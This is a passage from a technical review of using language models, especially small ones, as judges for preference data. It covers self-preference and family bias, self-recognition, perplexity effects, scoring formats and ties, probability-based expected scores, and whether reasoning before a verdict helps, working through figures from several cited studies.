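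Much of this trend could come from ordinary mistakes. A very small model's responses usually lose to a 70-billion-parameter model's, so when the small model judges these pairs, its mistakes mostly favour its own responses. If the panel preferred the small model's response in 8% of pairs, a judge that guessed at random would choose its own response in 50% and have a DBG score of 42, almost exactly the smallest Qwen model's score.

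The same problem affects Llama 3.1 8B. Its base version scored 25.6 when it compared its responses with those of the instruction-trained version. The published figures imply that it chose its own response in about 44% of pairs, while the panel preferred the base version's response in 18%. Guessing would have produced a higher score, about 32. The instruction-trained version scored only 0.2, but its responses were usually better, so random errors would have lowered its score and could have hidden some bias.

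The comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because the panel rated their responses almost equally and guessing would barely change either score. The better estimate of self-preference in small judges is therefore about 6 to 8 points, though each score has a margin of error of roughly five points.

### Style and training data

The DBG score fell when Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' responses in the same style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test. An "attractive" style lowered the score of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2, and a humorous style lowered the score of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 8.4 to 5.9.

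The judge may have lost some of the stylistic cues that identified its own responses. But DeepSeek-V3 may also have improved the weaker responses, which would bring the panel's win rate closer to 50% and reduce the part of the score that comes from errors. An analysis of the responses' numerical representations suggested that their meaning had changed little, but a response can become much more readable while keeping the same meaning.

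Training two models on the same data had a larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, apparently in their base versions, scored 10.5 and 2.1 before they were fine-tuned on the same 200,000 conversations, and 2.1 and 1.1 afterward. The sum of the two scores, which cancels out the panel's effect, fell from 12.6 to 3.2. For the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately, the sum was 13.7.

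Shared training data may have given the two judges more similar standards. It probably also made their responses more alike, leaving fewer differences that could lead a judge to prefer its own. Either explanation suggests that much of these models' self-preference comes from differences in their training.

### Favouring a relative

A judge may also favour responses from a model in its own family. Mikhailov and colleagues measured this in *PRIMEAPE*, using responses that human annotators had already compared. They calculated how much more often a judge favoured a related model's responses than the annotators did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges, mostly from other companies. If a judge favours the related model 8 points more than the annotators do, and the controls favour it 3 points more, the family preference is 5 points.

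In the six languages other than English, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the responses of Llama 3.3 70B by 5.3 points on this measure (95% interval 3.0 to 8.0). In English, where the related model was the older Llama 3 70B, the preference was 5.2 points. The effect was largest for overall quality in the six languages (10.0 points) and smallest for safety (2.0).

Random errors could also account for some of the apparent self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B was close to chance when judging overall quality in English, and a judge's random errors pull the win rates it gives towards 50%. If annotators preferred the related model less than half the time, those errors would raise its win rate and look like favouritism. The control judges correct for this only if they make about as many errors as the judge being tested.

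Judges don't always favour responses from themselves or related models. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own responses by 3.2 points relative to the annotators and controls, while GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0 points and disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0. No small judge in this test graded its own responses, so the figure for Llama 3.1 8B is only indirect evidence about self-judging.

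### Recognising one's own text

A model might favour its own responses because it recognises them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* with Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model summarised news articles from two datasets. It then compared its summaries with those written by people and by the other models, saying in one prompt which summary was better and in another which it had written.

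Without extra training, Llama 2 7B could tell its own summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In pairwise comparisons, it reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the two summaries swapped places, so the researchers averaged its confidence over both orders. When it scored one summary at a time, its scores differed little, whoever or whatever wrote the summary.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles, and both models reached over 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose almost linearly with the ability to recognise their own text. Training on one dataset carried over to the other.

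The experiment makes a causal link between self-recognition and self-preference plausible but doesn't establish it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same linear relationship between the two. The researchers take this as evidence that the relationship isn't a side effect of the recognition training. However, training a model to choose between two summaries for any reason may change its answers to both the recognition and preference questions together.

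Results for individual pairs also suggest a common cause. Before the recognition training, Llama 2 7B's confidence that it had written a summary was correlated with its confidence that the summary was better, with a Kendall's tau of 0.73 on one dataset and 0.50 on the other. These values are high for a model that couldn't recognise its own summaries among those of other models. After the training, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. The model may have based both answers on the same feature of the text, such as how natural it seemed.

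When researchers swapped the author labels on the summaries, Llama 2 7B showed no clear change in its preferences. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own.

### Favouring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a cause that doesn't require recognition. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text is to the model:

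perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 4 if every token had a probability of one quarter. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability. A judge that gives predictable text higher scores will therefore tend to favour its own responses, as well as another model's responses if they are equally predictable.

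Wataoka and colleagues tested the judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two models. They grouped the pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Nearly all the judges favoured the response with lower perplexity. Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and two other models with 12 or 13 billion parameters showed this tendency more strongly than people did.

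Random errors can't easily explain this result, because they would make a judge's choices depend less on perplexity. The comparison with people also accounts for the possibility that predictable responses are often better. But those four models date from 2023, and the size of the effect may differ in newer small judges. The paper reports a similar pattern in more capable models, including Llama 3.1.

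Predictability probably doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the outputs of twelve models by their perplexity for each of nine open-weight judges. Within the most predictable (lowest-perplexity) quarter, the judges still favoured their own outputs on programming problems, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference. On medical questions, the ratio was only 1.03.

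Responses within that quarter can still differ in perplexity, and a judge's own are probably among the most predictable, so the comparison doesn't remove the effect completely. In the same paper, self-preference differed clearly between outputs that a judge identified as its own and those it didn't. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge identified as its own.

### Larger and newer judges

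Self-preference hasn't disappeared in larger models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. The smallest model of known size had 27 billion parameters.

The study's main measure compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. If a judge ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the bias is +2. The bias averaged +1.22 positions and was positive for all eight judges, ranging from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

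Ranking errors alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because they would move a weak model's answers up towards the middle but a strong model's answers down. Claude Opus 5, whose answers had the best average rank, still ranked its own answers almost one position higher than the other judges did. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't yet show whether the models' rankings of their own answers or the other judges' rankings were closer to expert opinion.

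Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was +1.24 with the names hidden and +1.15 with them shown. Removing the scoring rubric also made little difference, with a bias of +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions.

These results also weaken the case for choosing a larger judge to avoid self-preference. The smallest model of known size had the least bias, and one of the strongest commercial models had the most.

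### Reducing the bias

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that only changes the prompt. The judge picks the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that wins on most of the five wins overall. This should stop a single familiar feature, such as formatting, from deciding the comparison.

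Self-preference was measured on pairs of responses that two stronger models had scored as almost equal. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own response in both presentation orders, minus the share in which it picks a designated response in both orders when other models wrote the pair.

| Judge | Own response | Designated response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.8% | 41.8% | +18.1 points |
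| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.0% | 8.2% | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 points |

The negative scores don't show that Llama and Mistral disfavor their own responses. Either response in a pair can be the designated one, so a rate of 8% means the judge picked the same winner in both orders in only about 16% of pairs. Position decided most of the other pairs, so any other preference would be hard to detect. Gemma 3 12B was much more consistent, so its large positive score is more meaningful.

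Even that score may not measure only self-preference. If Gemma prefers a style that it also writes in, it will choose its own responses more often. The comparison with other models' pairs doesn't remove this effect, because in those pairs the designated response is as likely as the other to have that style. Control judges, which Mikhailov and colleagues used, would help separate self-preference from a preference for the style.

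The five-part prompt lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had a strong bias, including Gemma 3 12B. Most of the improvement came from one very large model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three must have been between about 10% and 19%, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

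The remedy may be hard to use with smaller models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B often failed to give five readable verdicts in one reply.

### When every candidate is the model's own

When a model judges a preference pair made of two of its own responses, a fixed bonus for its own text does not change which one is preferred. Suppose the responses deserve 7.0 and 6.5 out of ten, and the model adds one point to each. The scores become 8.0 and 7.5, so the better response still scores higher.

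Suppose a judge would give the better of two responses 8.0 and the other 7.5, but takes off half a point for each unit of perplexity. If the better response has a perplexity of 4 and the other has a perplexity of 2, their scores become 6.0 and 6.5, and the judge labels the worse response as the better one.

A preference for predictable text may affect self-judging in this way, but this is an inference, because Wataoka and colleagues tested responses from different models, not several attempts by one model. Perplexity probably varies less among one model's attempts, so the effect could be weaker in self-judging. But those attempts are often close in quality, so even a weak preference could decide between them.

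Favouring predictable text isn't always a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the default responses, generated without random sampling, were better than average. The preference does most harm when the model has learned something false, because its most predictable answer then repeats the error. It could also lead the model to underrate good but unusual writing.

Training could strengthen the effect. If the judge tends to choose the more predictable response, DPO makes similar responses more probable, and so even more predictable to the judge in the next round. The model's responses would gradually become less varied. Song and colleagues observed a loss of variety when Qwen1.5 7B was trained on its own verdicts, but they didn't test whether predictability was the cause.

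A developer can check for this with little extra computation, since the model already calculates the probability of every token it writes. The developer compares how often the judge chooses the response with lower perplexity to how often people do in a sample of the same pairs. If the figures were 70% for the judge and 55% for people, the judge would be relying too much on predictability. The average per token is the right measure because the total probability of a text falls as the text gets longer.

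Ordinary self-preference still matters if the candidates include a response by a person or another model, because the judge may score that response too low. It is also risky to use the latest version of the model to compare its own responses with an earlier version's. The judge may score its own responses higher because they are more familiar, which would look like an improvement that people wouldn't see.

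## Scoring formats and how the score is read

A judge's verdict depends partly on the format the developer asks for. Given the same response, the same small model might answer "accept", "4" or "85". These formats differ in how finely they separate one response from another, which matters a good deal when all the responses come from one model. The developer can also use either the rating the judge writes or the probabilities behind it. Both options take few resources, and using the probabilities raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

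### The main formats

Six formats are common:

- In accept-or-reject judging, the judge reads one response and answers with one word.
- For a 1–5 rating, it gives one response a number, usually with a description of each level, such as 3 for acceptable.
- With an additive five-point rubric, it awards a point for each requirement that the response meets and reports the total.
- A 0–100 score works like the 1–5 rating but offers 101 whole numbers.
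- For a pairwise verdict, it reads two responses and names the better one, sometimes with options for a tie or a slight preference.
- For pairwise scores, it reads two responses together and gives each its own number. The difference shows how strong the preference is, but the order of the responses can still affect it.

The wording of a scale can matter even when its length stays the same. Yuan and colleagues compared their additive rubric with an older five-point prompt that described the levels as separate grades of quality. The model ordered 65.1% of pairs as people did when it used the additive rubric, but only about 26% when it used the older prompt. Guessing would order half the pairs correctly, so the model probably gave many pairs the same score under the older prompt, and the measure probably counted those ties as errors. Much of the gap may therefore reflect more ties rather than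 worse judgment. The test used Llama 2 70B, so the result may not hold for a small judge.

### Ties at the top

Gondara and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with Qwen3.5-9B. They used 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many models answer the same prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers. The judge's instruction differed only in its last line across the three pointwise formats. The judge answered without any reasoning, and they always took its most likely answer.

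The table shows how often two or more responses tied for the judge's top score, and how often the judge's top choice was also one of GPT-4's top choices. When responses tied, the program picked one of them at random.

| Format | Prompts with a tie at the top | Top choice agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77% | 50.5% |
| 1–5 rating | 64% | 57.2% |
| 0–100 score | 40% | 61.6% |
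| Verdict against one fixed response | 36% | 52.6% |
| Tournament of pairwise verdicts | 10% | 53.6% |
| Random choice | – | 35.7% |

Random choice agrees with GPT-4 as often as it does because most prompts had only about four responses, and GPT-4 gave its top score to more than one of them on 28% of prompts. On a scale where 0% is random choice and 100% is perfect agreement, accept-or-reject judging reached 23%, the 1–5 rating 33% and the 0–100 score 40%.

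Ties under accept-or-reject scoring result almost entirely from the format. If a judge accepts half of all responses, and its verdicts on four responses are independent, there are 16 equally likely patterns of verdicts. The judge accepts exactly one response in only four of them, so the top score ties in the other 12, or 75% of cases, close to the measured 77%. A more accurate judge would still produce ties, because it would still have only two possible answers.

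Such ties matter less when the developer builds preference pairs. In the same example, all four responses get the same verdict in only two of the 16 patterns, so 87.5% of prompts still have an accepted response to pair with a rejected one. But the developer can't tell which accepted response is best or which rejected one is worst, and so loses the benefit of pairing the best with the worst. Self-judging would probably produce fewer usable pairs, because a model's responses to one prompt tend to be similar, which makes a judge more likely to accept or reject all of them.

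Fewer ties don't guarantee better choices. The tournament had by far the fewest ties, but its winner matched GPT-4's choice less often than the top-scoring response on a 1–5 scale did. Position bias is part of the reason, since each pair was compared in only one order. When a format breaks ties using something other than quality, it replaces random choices with consistently biased ones, which can be worse for training.

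### Why 101 possible scores give about ten levels

Qwen3.5-9B used only 33 of the 101 available scores, and 95.9% of the scores it gave were multiples of five. It used some multiples of five far more than others, as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the larger judge in the experiment, which gave 70.2% of the responses a score of 45, 65, 75 or 85. The judges probably learned this from text written by people, who also tend to grade in round numbers.

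Counting the scores that a judge uses overstates how finely it grades, because a score used once counts as much as one used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues instead calculate the number of equally used levels that would produce the same share of ties. If a judge used n levels equally often, two random responses would have the same score with probability 1/n. More generally, where p(k) is the share of responses with score k:

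effective levels = 1 / Σ p(k)²

The number of effective levels a judge uses is 1 divided by the probability that two random responses get the same score. A judge that gives 85 to half of the responses, 75 to a quarter and 65 to a quarter has 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 2.7 effective levels. Qwen3.5-9B gave two random responses the same 0–100 score 10.1% of the time, which gives 9.9 effective levels, and the same 1–5 rating 30.4% of the time, which gives 3.3.

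A second measure, based on entropy, gives rare scores more weight and yields 12.4 levels for Qwen3.5-9B's 0–100 scale. Across the three judges, the two measures give about 7 to 12 levels. The 0–100 scale therefore has two to three times the resolution of a 1–5 rating, although its range is twenty times as large.

Even with ten levels, ties for the top score are common. Four unrelated responses would tie 19% of the time if all ten levels were used equally, but Qwen3.5-9B's 0–100 scores tied on 40% of prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar scores, which makes ties more likely. This pool mixed responses from many models, and ties would probably be more common among several attempts by one model.

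### A correlation that hides ties

Some published comparisons favour coarse formats because of how they measure agreement. Versions of Kendall's tau treat ties differently. Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, including ties, which add nothing to the numerator. Tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties, which raises the result.

For example, if GPT-4 ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the judge accepts A and B but rejects C, then two of the three pairs are in the right order and the third is a tie. Tau-a is 2 / 3 = 0.67, while tau-b is 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82. Yet a developer who picks one of the accepted responses at random gets the best one only half the time.

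The choice between tau-a and tau-b reverses the ranking of formats for Qwen3.5-9B. Accept or reject ranks above the 0–100 score by tau-b (0.517 against 0.502) but below it by tau-a (0.210 against 0.398). For choosing training data, tau-a or the agreement of the top choice is the better guide, because both account for the random picks a developer must make when scores tie.

### Whether the format changes the trained model

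Gondara and colleagues found that these differences between formats had no detectable effect on the trained models, or students, even though the formats selected very different data. When the researchers kept a tenth of the prompts, on average only 2% of the examples that either of two formats selected were selected by both. When they kept half, the overlap was 15%. Perhaps the pool held so many good enough responses that any reasonable format found plenty of them.

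Accept-or-reject scoring may be worse than scoring on a 1–5 or 0–100 scale. Students trained on its selections had lower win rates than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, and lower than those trained on 0–100 selections in 11 of 12. These comparisons are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments, because four evaluation judges assessed the same students at three data sizes. The experiment could not rule out differences of up to 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the evaluation judge.

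DeepSeek-V4-Flash made all the selections, so no student learned from a small judge's choices. In each pointwise format, its top choices agreed with GPT-4 at a rate within one point of Qwen3.5-9B's, so the result may hold for Qwen3.5-9B too. It is weak evidence about an older judge such as Llama 3 8B, whose errors might matter more than the format.

### The range of the scale

Changing from 1–5 to 0–100 changes both the number of levels and the size of the numbers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to isolate the effect of the numbers' size by allowing fractions on every scale, so that a response could get 3.7 out of 5. Twelve graduate students and six model judges scored 150 items from six test sets on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Mistral 7B was the only small judge.

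The main measure, the intraclass correlation, is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater consistently scores higher than the other. If people give three responses 1, 2 and 3 and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

| Judge | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of all six judges | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
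| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the closest agreement with people overall. Mistral 7B did best on the 0–100 scale, but a difference of 0.05 over 150 items could be due to chance. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, which most resemble the open-ended prompts used in self-judging, the six judges' average agreed best with people on the 0–10 scale, which did worst overall. These results don't support a general rule about which scale is best for small judges.

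The measure is also not ideal for self-judging, because it penalises constant overscoring, which leaves the preference pairs unchanged.

A more worrying result for small judges is that Mistral 7B's scores for open-ended responses changed considerably when only the scale changed. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. On the open-ended responses in MT-Bench, Mistral's scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.479 across the scales, the lowest of the six judges, whose average was 0.740. On tests of sentence similarity and toxicity, Mistral's figure was above 0.93. Some of the change on MT-Bench is random, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1 and would not have repeated all their scores even on the same scale.

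### Reading the score from probabilities

Just before a judge writes its rating, it has a probability for every token that could come next, including "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5". The usual method keeps only the likeliest rating and discards the rest. The expected score uses all five:

expected score = Σ k × P(k), for k from 1 to 5

If the judge also gives some probability to tokens that aren't ratings, the developer divides the result by the total probability of the five ratings.

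Here are two answers whose likeliest rating is 4:

| Answer | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.8 |

A's expected score is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.25 = 4.2, and B's is 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.8. The written ratings tie, but the probabilities show that the judge was closer to giving A a 5 and B a 3.

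Averaging repeated ratings approximates the expected score but takes more computation. With three ratings averaged per answer, A would score higher than B 71% of the time, tie 21% of the time, and score lower 7% of the time. The expected score separates them with one grading each. This comparison assumes that the judge writes nothing before the rating. If it writes a justification first, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, the rating probabilities depend on that justification.

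The extra detail is useful only if the probabilities track quality, and tests suggest that they do. Researchers compared the two ways of reading a score with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, and the expected score was generally more accurate. When Llama 3.1 8B judged RewardBench without writing out its reasoning, using the expected score raised its accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. That removes about a quarter of the judge's errors and, by the formula 2p − 1, raises the remaining training signal from 0.44 to 0.59.

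Breaking ties could account for a gain of this size. If 20% of pairs had equal ratings and each tie counted as half right, ordering 85% of those pairs correctly would add seven points. If so, a judge that rarely gives equal ratings would gain less.

The method needs the judge's token probabilities. A developer who runs a small judge locally always has them, but some commercial services don't provide them. The method is simplest with single-digit scores, because some models write a number such as 85 as two tokens.

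Using expected scores could also change how the formats compare. Gondara and colleagues used only the most likely answer, and they point out that using probabilities would make even accept-or-reject verdicts nearly continuous. For example, two responses that both get "accept" might have acceptance probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70. The 0–100 score's advantage comes largely from having fewer ties, so using expected scores might reduce or eliminate it.

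### The probability of "Yes"

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, used this idea with the simplest format of all. The judge reads one response and answers whether it is good, with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scores 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35. A judge that leans towards "Yes" can still order responses correctly, because only the difference between their scores matters.

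Garg and colleagues used RewardBench to compare this method with the approach of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model writes out a score of up to five. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

| Judge | Probability of "Yes" | Written score | Highest possible result for the written score with half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
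| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 49.8% | 74.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.1% | 17.4% | 58.7% |

The gaps of 28 to 61 points are suspiciously large. Guessing would be right on 50% of pairs, but Mistral 7B's written scores were right on only 17.4%, and on 1.6% of coding pairs. A judge could be wrong that often only if it could tell which response was better. More likely, ties counted as errors. By the paper's definition, a judgment is correct only when the better response scores strictly higher, and Garg and colleagues note that written scores were often equal for both responses. Unreadable scores may have added to the errors.

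Half credit for each tie would be fairer, since a developer can break ties at random. The paper doesn't report how many pairs tied, but the best case for the written scores is that every pair they failed to order correctly was a tie. Mistral 7B, which ordered 17.4% of pairs correctly, would then get half credit for the other 82.6% and score 58.7%. Even in that case, the probability of "Yes" stays ahead on average for all three judges, though by only about three points for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It doesn't stay ahead in every category. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's written scores could reach 70.2%, compared with 56.2% for the probability of "Yes".

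#### Different prompts for different questions

The two methods also used different prompts. For the "Yes" method, a GPT model wrote a set of candidate prompts for each kind of question, and Garg and colleagues kept the ones that worked best for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 RewardBench items per category. The written scores came from a general rubric. Choosing prompts on items from the test set gives the "Yes" method an advantage, although the small samples and the different model limit it.

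The prompts for safety questions probably helped the judge more. They describe the response as a refusal and ask whether the refusal is appropriate. A judge could do well by answering "Yes" to refusals and "No" to other responses, without considering whether the request was dangerous. Llama 3 8B (87.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (93.2%) both scored highest on safety.

The expected-score comparison was a fair test because it used one prompt and changed only how the developer reads the answer. Its seven-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B is therefore a better guide to what the probabilities contribute.

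#### Subtler differences between responses

Garg and colleagues also ran the "Yes" method on RM-Bench, a test set designed around subtle errors and differences in style, and got much weaker results.

| Judge | Chat: RewardBench | Chat: RM-Bench | Coding: RewardBench | Coding: RM-Bench | Mathematics: RewardBench | Mathematics: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.6% | 50.7% | 73.9% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 48.7% |
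| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 68.7% | 83.1% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 54.0% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 52.1% |

Mistral 7B's mathematics result fell from 96.2% to 52.1%, barely better than guessing. The judge was probably not checking the solutions in RewardBench. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters scored 88.1% on the same pairs, so the right and wrong solutions probably differ in some easily visible way, such as style.

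Responses from the same model are also likely to differ subtly, so the RM-Bench results are probably closer to what a developer should expect in self-judging. At 55% accuracy, the wrong labels cancel out most of the correct ones and leave a tenth of the training signal. Reading the score from probabilities can recover a preference that rounding hides, but only if the judge has one. Garg and colleagues nevertheless trained Mistral 7B on preferences it produced this way (see the section on self-rewarding and meta-rewarding).

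The method also fails if the judge doesn't begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". Garg and colleagues found that whether smaller models did so depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Four small models specialised in mathematics did worse than general models, perhaps because their training had taught them to start working through a problem instead. If "Yes" and "No" together have a probability of only 2%, the score depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers, so a developer should check the total probability of the two words as well as the score.

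### Scoring one response or comparing two

In the tests of expected scores, small judges often did better when they scored responses one at a time, while GPT-4o often did better when it saw both together. This may be because a comparison makes the judge keep track of two texts and exposes it to position bias, which is worse in small judges. A stronger judge can use the second response to notice what the first one lacks.

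Qwen3.5-9B agreed with GPT-4's top choice more often when it scored responses from 0 to 100 than when it compared them in a tournament. Balancing the order of the responses in the tournament might have closed some of the gap.

Song and colleagues' mathematics results seem to point the other way, because Llama 3 8B and Yi-1.5 9B gained more from a tournament than from marking their solutions one at a time. However, the marking used only two labels, correct and incorrect, which is the coarsest pointwise format. Expected scores from a finer scale might have done better.

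The gap between scoring formats may also depend on the subject. Garg and colleagues compared the "Yes" method with pairwise verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. The averages on RewardBench were close, at 82.6% for "Yes" and 80.9% for pairwise verdicts. In mathematics, though, pairwise verdicts were right on 73.4% of pairs and the "Yes" method on 59.5%. Two solutions with different final answers can't both be right, so a judge that sees both can infer that at least one is wrong, which it can't do when it sees only one.

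For most open-ended prompts, a 1–5 rating read as an expected score is a sensible starting point for a small self-judge, and it needs fewer judgments than comparing every pair. A developer can then compare its accuracy with that of pairwise verdicts on human-labelled pairs of the model's own responses. With 200 labelled pairs, each accuracy would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the developer could easily miss a gain as large as Llama 3.1 8B's.

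## Reasoning before the verdict

In Yuan and colleagues' self-judging loop, the judge writes a justification and then a score. Writing out the reasoning first often makes a small judge's scores less accurate, even though it gives the model room to work out its answer. Reasoning helps more when the judge chooses between two responses, and most when the model has been trained to reason.

### Worse scores but better choices

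Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran each expected-score test described in the previous section both with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The table shows the accuracy of three small judges, calculated from the probabilities behind each verdict. When the judge saw two responses together, the researchers averaged over both orders.

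| Judge | Task | RewardBench: with reasoning | RewardBench: without | MT-Bench: with reasoning | MT-Bench: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Score one response | 72.7% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Score two together | 72.1% | 76.8% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Choose between two | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Score one response | 63.8% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 74.0% |
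| Mistral 7B | Score two together | 68.1% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Choose between two | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Score one response | 64.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Score two together | 70.5% | 70.8% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Choose between two | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

All three judges scored single responses more accurately without reasoning, and all three chose between responses more accurately with it.

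Wang and colleagues explain the worse scores by a loss of uncertainty. Suppose a response is clearly organised but skips a step. A judge that notices the organisation gives it a 4, and one that notices the gap gives it a 3. If the judge answers at once, it might put 60% of its probability on 4 and 40% on 3, for an expected score of 3.6. If it reasons first, it may write only about the organisation and then put almost all its probability on 4. In general:

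P(rating) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(rating | reasoning)

The sum covers every line of reasoning the judge might write. A single explanation gives only one term of it.

The measurements fit this account. On RewardBench, the typical standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's ratings was about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.5 with it. Dropping the reasoning raised pointwise accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the expected rating was used as the score, but by only 1.4 when the most likely rating was used. These averages include GPT-4o, which gained little.

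The effect may differ in size on harder test sets. Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.7 points on RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs. Working through the problem ought to help on these pairs, but visible clues may also make quick judgments unusually accurate.

Choosing between two responses is different because the judge has to compare them and give its verdict in one token. Reasoning first lets it do part of the comparison before it answers. Scoring both responses together has a similar effect, since the two scores are a step towards the comparison, and reasoning made less difference in that case.

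Prometheus-2-7B's fall to 33.4% needs another explanation, because guessing would score 50%. The model was trained to write a critique before its verdict, so a request for an immediate choice was unlike anything in its training. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost only 3.5 and 8.0 points on the same test, and their results are a better guide to how other small judges would perform.

Reasoning also didn't make Prometheus's written verdicts reliable. They scored only 51.5%, and the 75.4% comes from its probabilities. If the verdict changes when the two responses swap order, it counts as a tie worth half a point, so a judge that nearly always chose by position would also score about 50%.

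### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

Mikhailov and colleagues asked their twelve judges for a rationale before each verdict. Average macro-F1 rose by 1.4 points when a judge gave all five verdicts in one reply, but fell by 1.5 points when each criterion was judged in a separate request.

The rise came from the three weakest judges, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These three gained 7.0 points on average, partly because their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. The other nine judges must have lost about half a point on average.

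With separate requests, the largest loss was 4.6 points, on truthfulness. Perhaps having to explain its verdict makes a judge more likely to report a difference, even though the annotators called 72% of the pairs a tie on truthfulness. The researchers didn't test this.

A rationale is also a poor way to catch a wrong verdict. In a follow-up test, people read 390 rationales without seeing the question or the responses, and said which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, its rationale supported that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time. Discarding verdicts that contradict their rationales would therefore miss most of the errors.

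Small judges' rationales matched their verdicts less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. A program that inferred the verdict from the rationale agreed with the judge's actual verdict 60% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program made some mistakes, so the true figures may be higher, but the gap suggests that a small judge's verdict doesn't always follow from its rationale.

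### Models that have learned to reason

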